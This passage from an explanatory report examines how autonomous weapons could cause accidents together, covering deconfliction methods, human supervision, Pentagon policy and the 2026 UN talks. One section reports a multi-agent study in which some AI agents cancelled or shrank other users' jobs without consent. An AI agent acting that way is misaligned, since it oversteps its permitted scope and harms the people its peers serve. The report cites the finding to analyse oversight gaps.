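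The finding about diffused responsibility applies more directly to the people and AI agents who write weapons software and plan missions than to missiles, which don't leave problems to others unless their designers program such a boundary into them. If one team writes the battery's firing rules, another writes the drone's route planner and nobody has the job of testing them together, each team can do its own work well and still miss an accident that the two systems could cause together. A safety lead would help during this work, before any weapon is launched.

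### Separate agents for separate users

Weapons that belong to different commands or allies are more like agents that work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, a full clinic calendar, and group orders or bookings. The users' requests competed, but useful compromises were possible.

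Separate agents did worse in all four settings. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. The figures are percentages of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where they are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they displaced. The clinic figures are for cases in which the relevant facts arrived over several calls.

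| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

When the separate agents sharing a computing budget could not communicate, they succeeded in only 7% of cases with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better without talking to each other (81%) than when they talked (about 70%). The silent agents could still read shared patient notes, which suggests that a good common record can help more than conversation. For weapons, the equivalent would be a shared, current picture of who is where.

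Some of the failures probably have little to do with weapons. As the groups sharing a budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, but a drone is unlikely to stay inactive in a battle just because many others are present.

The agents' interference with each other is more worrying. GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. The group as a whole usually scored higher in episodes with such interference. Similarly, an alliance that judged its drones only by total targets destroyed could miss that one ally's drones were succeeding by wrecking another's missions.

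In the merge queue, the agents struggled mainly because they didn't know whose work mattered most. The order in which they merged changes agreed with the true order of value in only 19% to 49% of pairs, against at least 97% for the coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents the release manager's priorities and added a team lead who dropped the last item, both models reached 97% of the best outcome. Opus 5 did about as well with the priorities alone. This result probably carries over to weapons better than the others, because it depends on missing information rather than a quirk of language models. The jammer and the drone that needs the signal pose the same problem, since somebody has to decide whether the convoy or the rocket launcher matters more. The experiment suggests that a ranking given in advance can be enough, at least if the situation doesn't change afterwards.

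The group orders failed because requests often didn't reach the ordering agent in time, a problem armies would recognise. One user would make a request, such as ordering only a side dish, and an agent would then place an order for everybody. In 94% to 99% of the episodes that reached an order, somebody had sent the request to the agent placing it, but in only 47% to 67% had the request reached that agent's working context before it ordered. When it had, the order matched the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

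Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded when rerun, compared with 46% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. A weapon that can receive messages could make a similar check very quickly before firing. The check would not help a drone that has cut its communications link, or one whose ally is keeping radio silence and never sends the warning.

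## Whether rules, testing and human supervision can prevent these accidents

Most safeguards against accidents between weapons depend on communication, which often fails in combat. The enemy may jam a signal, a link may break, or a force may switch off its own transmitters to avoid being located. Arrangements made before launch are least affected by lost communication, but they are also the hardest to change when something unexpected happens.

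### Keeping weapons apart

The simplest method of deconfliction is to give each weapon its own area, height or time. For example, a drone might have a valley to itself below 300 metres until one o'clock, while friendly rockets pass overhead. Planners need to know where each weapon will be, but not how its software works, so the method suits weapons from different makers or allied countries. The method doesn't cover enemy weapons unless both sides agree to stay out of some area.

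Separation works without a radio link, but each weapon still needs an accurate position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone may have to estimate its position from its speed and heading. An error of 2% of the distance flown would put it a kilometre off after 50 kilometres, so a 500-metre gap between sectors would no longer be enough. Even without jamming, wind can delay a drone. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour needs 24 minutes to cover 40 kilometres in still air, but 32 minutes against a headwind of 25 kilometres an hour. If a friendly battery holds its fire for only 30 minutes, the drone will still be in range when firing resumes.

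Planners also have to keep apart the munitions that the weapons fire. A drone whose missiles can find their own targets eight kilometres away needs a gap of more than eight kilometres. Wide gaps make the weapons less useful, because enemy trucks can escape into them, and an enemy who discovers where the gaps are will use them.

### Identifying friendly aircraft

Weapons that share airspace can use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an air-defence battery sends a coded query to an aircraft. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one doesn't show that it is hostile, because friendly aircraft with broken transponders, old codes or orders to stay silent don't send valid replies either. An army may also be unwilling to put secret codes on a cheap drone that could crash in enemy territory.

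Suppose 200 friendly drones and ten enemy ones pass a battery in a day, and 2% of the friendly ones fail to reply. Four of the 14 silent drones are then friendly, or 29%. If jamming raises the failure rate to 20%, 40 of the 50 silent drones are friendly, or 80%. With no change to the battery itself, a rule to fire at anything silent would now target mostly friendly drones.

Another approach is to stop a weapon from firing towards friendly aircraft. The US Army has used a rapid-fire gun system called C-RAM to protect bases in Iraq and Afghanistan from rockets and mortar rounds, which can arrive within seconds. The system detects and tracks incoming rounds, and its software sets no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft. A person gives final approval to fire. Scharre uses C-RAM as an example of how people and automation can make up for each other's mistakes. A no-fire sector can protect a helicopter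 that the operator has overlooked, and the operator can hold fire if the software has missed one.

A no-fire sector protects an aircraft only if the system knows accurately enough where the aircraft is. A helicopter flying at 60 metres a second could be 120 metres from its last known position after two seconds, and 3.6 kilometres away after a minute. If the system loses track of the helicopter, the software has to keep widening the sector until the gun can hardly fire anywhere, or the risk of hitting the helicopter grows. A drone that isn't transmitting gets no sector unless a radar or a person identifies it as friendly.

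### Dividing tasks and ranking goals

Weapons of one force can also avoid accidents by dividing up the targets. A central computer can assign each target to one drone, or the drones can hold a kind of auction in which the closest takes each target. Either method stops two drones from diving into the same radar. If the drones lose contact, they can keep their last assignments, but a target survives if its drone crashes. They could instead take over the target of any drone that goes silent, but a drone may be silent only because of jamming, and then two will attack the same target.

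Better software cannot entirely solve this. Two parties cannot become certain that they have agreed on a plan if any message between them might get lost. Computer scientists described this problem in the 1970s, and it is now called the two generals' problem. Suppose a drone sends a battery a request to hold fire and the battery sends back an acceptance. The battery cannot detect whether its acceptance arrived, so the drone has to send a confirmation, and then the drone cannot detect whether its confirmation arrived.

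Designers can, however, choose what happens when a message is lost. If the battery holds fire until it receives word that the drone has left, losing that message leaves the base exposed. If it instead resumes firing at a fixed time, it could shoot down the force's own drone when a message saying that the drone is late fails to arrive.

Dividing tasks doesn't help when two tasks interfere with each other, as when the jammer blocks the signal the drone needs. A commander has to rank the goals, and both weapons can store the ranking and use it under radio silence. But the ranking can go out of date. For example, protecting a convoy may matter more than destroying a rocket launcher, but only until the convoy has unloaded its ammunition.

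A strict ranking can also paralyse a weapon. If a drone's first rule is never to endanger a friendly aircraft, it will never fire, because there is always some chance that one is nearby. Someone has to set an acceptable level of risk, such as one in 10,000, and the drone has to be able to estimate the risk reasonably well. Even a good ranking does not help if neither weapon can detect the other.

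The table shows how each safeguard holds up when communication fails.

| Safeguard | Jamming | Lost link to commanders | Radio silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Weapons may drift out of their sectors | Boundaries hold but nobody can move them | Works |
| IFF | Friendly aircraft may look unknown | Works until the codes expire | Friendly aircraft look unknown |
| No-fire sectors | Radar may lose the aircraft | Positions go out of date | Silent aircraft may get no sector |
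| Task assignment | Drones may attack the same target or miss one | Drones can still coordinate if they can reach each other | Only assignments made before launch work |
| Ranked goals | Weapons may not detect a conflict | Nobody can change the ranking | Works if both weapons carry the same ranking |

### Working with allies

Allies can use these safeguards together only if their systems share identification codes, maps and message formats, and if they agree on what the messages mean. For example, one ally's battery might respond to "hold fire" by only stopping new launches, while the other ally expects it to also destroy missiles it has already launched.

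Compatible equipment doesn't help if nobody passes on the information, as the case of the German frigate Hessen suggests. At a minimum, allies would need to tell each other where and when their autonomous weapons will operate, what these weapons will attack, and how to stop them.

That is much less than sharing code, which governments are reluctant to do. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, the delegate from Turkey, a NATO member, said that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. An ally that can't get this information can still test the other country's weapon from the outside, or keep its own weapons well away from it.

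### What joint testing can establish

A joint test can show whether two weapons recognise each other, whether their messages get through, and what happens when testers cut a link. If the weapons meet 300 times under realistic conditions without an accident, testers can also be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such encounters would cause one. That is enough to rule out a very high accident rate, but not to approve the pair for heavy use, since a 1% rate would mean about 50 accidents in 5,000 encounters.

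A test result applies only to the versions that the testers used. Suppose a friendly drone reports its position every second, and a battery removes the drone from its list of friendly aircraft after two seconds without a report. An update then makes the drone report only every three seconds, so that it is harder for the enemy to detect. The drone passes all its own tests and the battery has not changed, but the battery now keeps removing the drone from the list.

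Retesting after every software update is a lot of work. A force with five designs has 15 kinds of pair, counting each design paired with itself, and an update to one design affects five of them. If each design gets an update every two weeks, the force has 130 updates a year and 650 pairs to retest, not counting tests of larger groups. Engineers can do much of this in simulation and skip retesting for updates that clearly don't affect how a weapon moves, communicates or fires. An army could also freeze its software before an operation, but then it would have to wait to fix a newly discovered fault or respond to a new enemy tactic.

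### A person as the fail-safe

A human supervisor can sometimes stop an accident that nobody planned for, but only by acting fast enough. Fully autonomous weapons lack this safeguard by definition, so commanders who want it have to use a supervised weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

Suppose an operator takes 15 seconds to notice that a battery has fired at the wrong target, 42 seconds to understand what is happening and six seconds to stop it, for a total of 63 seconds. If the battery fires every two minutes, the operator can stop it after one shot. If it fires every ten seconds, it will fire seven times before the operator stops it. A better display that halved the time needed to understand the problem would only reduce the number of shots to five.

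Making the battery wait between shots would help more. If it had to pause for 90 seconds after each shot, unless a person approved the next one sooner, the operator could stop it after a single shot. But if the battery were exchanging fire with another weapon, the operator might have to understand both machines while being able to stop only one.

Waiting for an operator's approval can let missiles through in a real attack. A cruise missile that flies at 250 metres a second and first appears on radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in a minute. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the missile, the operator has 40 seconds to approve the launch. An operator who needs 30 seconds to check each target can approve only one launch in that time, so if four missiles arrive together, three will get through.

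Commanders can partly avoid this by approving a type of target in advance. For example, they might let a battery fire automatically at anything that flies like a missile, but require approval for everything else. This helps only if the software classifies targets correctly, and the Patriot operators' mistake with the Tornado began with a wrong classification.

Operators may also trust the machine too much to use the time they have, which is partly a reasonable response to experience. Suppose the software is correct on 999 of every 1,000 targets, and an operator catches 80% of its errors but also wrongly objects to 2% of its correct decisions. Over 1,000 targets, the operator will make an average of about 20 wrong objections and 0.8 correct ones. Because about 96% of the objections will be mistaken, commanders will probably teach operators to object less, which will make them less likely to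 catch the rare error.

Exercises can counteract this by including many more machine errors than operators would normally see. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. Operators also need a realistic way to check the machine, such as a camera or a separate radar, because someone who sees only the software's conclusion can do little except accept it or guess.

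A weapon needs a default behavior in case it loses its link to the human supervisor. Holding fire or returning home is usually safest for friendly forces, but it lets an enemy with a jammer defeat the weapon without shooting it down. Continuing the mission keeps the weapon useful, but no human can intervene if it makes a mistake, and conditions are already abnormal. Designers could set different defaults for different tasks, for example by letting a drone continue to film but not to fire.

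### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

Under the 2023 version, designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions that include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Officials can also waive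 the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive addresses interactions between weapons only indirectly. It requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour that results from complex operational environments, which include other weapons. A careful tester could take this as a reason to test weapons together, but the directive does not specifically require testing a new weapon with every other weapon it is likely to meet.

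After a software update, testers have to check that safety features still work and look for new states the weapon can enter. This would probably catch a fault inside the updated drone, but not necessarily one that appears only when the drone meets a battery whose software hasn't changed.

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. A law requiring human involvement in lethal decisions, as ARI proposes, would make at least that part of the policy harder to drop.

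### Rules between enemies

Rivals are unlikely to test their weapons together, but they can agree on how the weapons should behave when they meet. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed each other. The agreement required ships to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. The two countries also agreed to give warning of dangerous activities and to meet regularly to discuss incidents.

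In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could set minimum distances, forbid drones from locking their targeting radar onto the other side's vehicles, or keep autonomous weapons out of particularly tense areas. Neither side would have to reveal its software, because each can see from the outside whether the other is complying.

Distance would also give people time. Two drones that start eight kilometres apart and fly towards each other, each at 40 metres a second, would meet after 100 seconds, so the operator who needed 63 seconds in the earlier example could still intervene. A missile would cross the gap sooner, so the distance would have to depend on what the drones carry.

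Parts of the 1972 approach would be hard to apply to machines. Software can follow a rule to stay a kilometre away, but a general duty to be careful needs much more interpretation. A drone that has lost its navigation signal might break the rules without anyone intending it, and the other side's weapons would have to tolerate this. An enemy could also use a minimum-distance rule to drive drones away from something it wanted to hide.

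The most important limit is that such agreements are mainly for peacetime and crises, because once two countries are at war, their weapons are supposed to attack each other. An agreement could still help prevent the first accidental exchange, or set up a way to explain it before either government retaliates.

### The UN talks

For more than ten years, countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 could have started negotiations on a binding agreement but ended on 21 November without doing so. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the CCW's expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. Countries will decide afterwards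 whether it should be binding.

The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law covered these weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" even after other countries had agreed to leave the instrument's legal status open. By 3:30 on the last morning, the text used "elaborate" instead and no longer referred to prohibitions and restrictions.

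The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks countries serious about regulation will now have to pursue it elsewhere. A treaty among willing countries could standardise safeguards between allies, but it would do little about encounters between American and Russian weapons if neither country joined.

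The draft rules focus on civilians and human control. The parts most relevant to accidents between weapons are in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 working draft. It called on states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. It also called for testing, including realistic simulations, and for reviews of updates that significantly changed how a weapon selected or attacked targets.

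These limits would reduce the damage from many accidents, including ones that nobody had foreseen. But the draft had no provision on separate autonomous weapons affecting each other. Two weapons could each stay within their permitted areas and still meet where those areas overlapped, and one shared fault could still cause 50 attacks by 50 drones limited to one attack each. Under the draft, states should also make sure that weapons could be deactivated in time "and/or" had a mechanism such as self-destruction. A weapon that destroyed itself at the end of its mission could apparently satisfy this provision even if nobody could stop it earlier.

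The expert group adopted a later version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says this version doesn't fully reflect the progress made in the talks. At a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, the group's chair listed the report's main subjects, including human judgement, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention interactions between separate weapons.

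Under the September report's definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system can include one or more weapons, along with other technology, as long as the parts are "operating together" and can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The chair said the new wording meant the same, but this is doubtful, according to the article, because sensors, computers and weapons in a network can work together in combinations that nobody can list beforehand.

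If the broader reading is right, ten drones that share a target list might count as one system, and a state that reviewed or tested it would have to consider how the drones affect each other. The battery and the silent drone would probably still count as two systems, because they don't operate together. The wording would therefore be more useful for preventing accidents within a network than between weapons whose owners never connected them.

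The requirements for human control also do not rule out weapons reacting to each other. Turkey said it understood the report to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. Two weapons are most likely to start fighting by mistake when protecting themselves, for example if each treats the other's defensive shot as an attack. Russia wants each state to decide how to exercise control, so neighbouring countries could follow different rules.

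In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports a July draft's requirements that weapons be tested in "realistic and variable operational environments" and be predictable and reliable. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would protect civilians but do less to prevent fratricide, because an ally's radar is also military and may look much like the enemy's.

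An existing legal principle might help in some cases. The December draft prohibited using weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires in the circumstances. If commanders knew that two weapons might interact unpredictably near a town, this rule could forbid them from using both there. But the law of war mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer fighting, not an army's own equipment. The draft required states to investigate incidents that might have broken that law, so it would not require an investigation if two friendly drones destroyed each other over an empty field.
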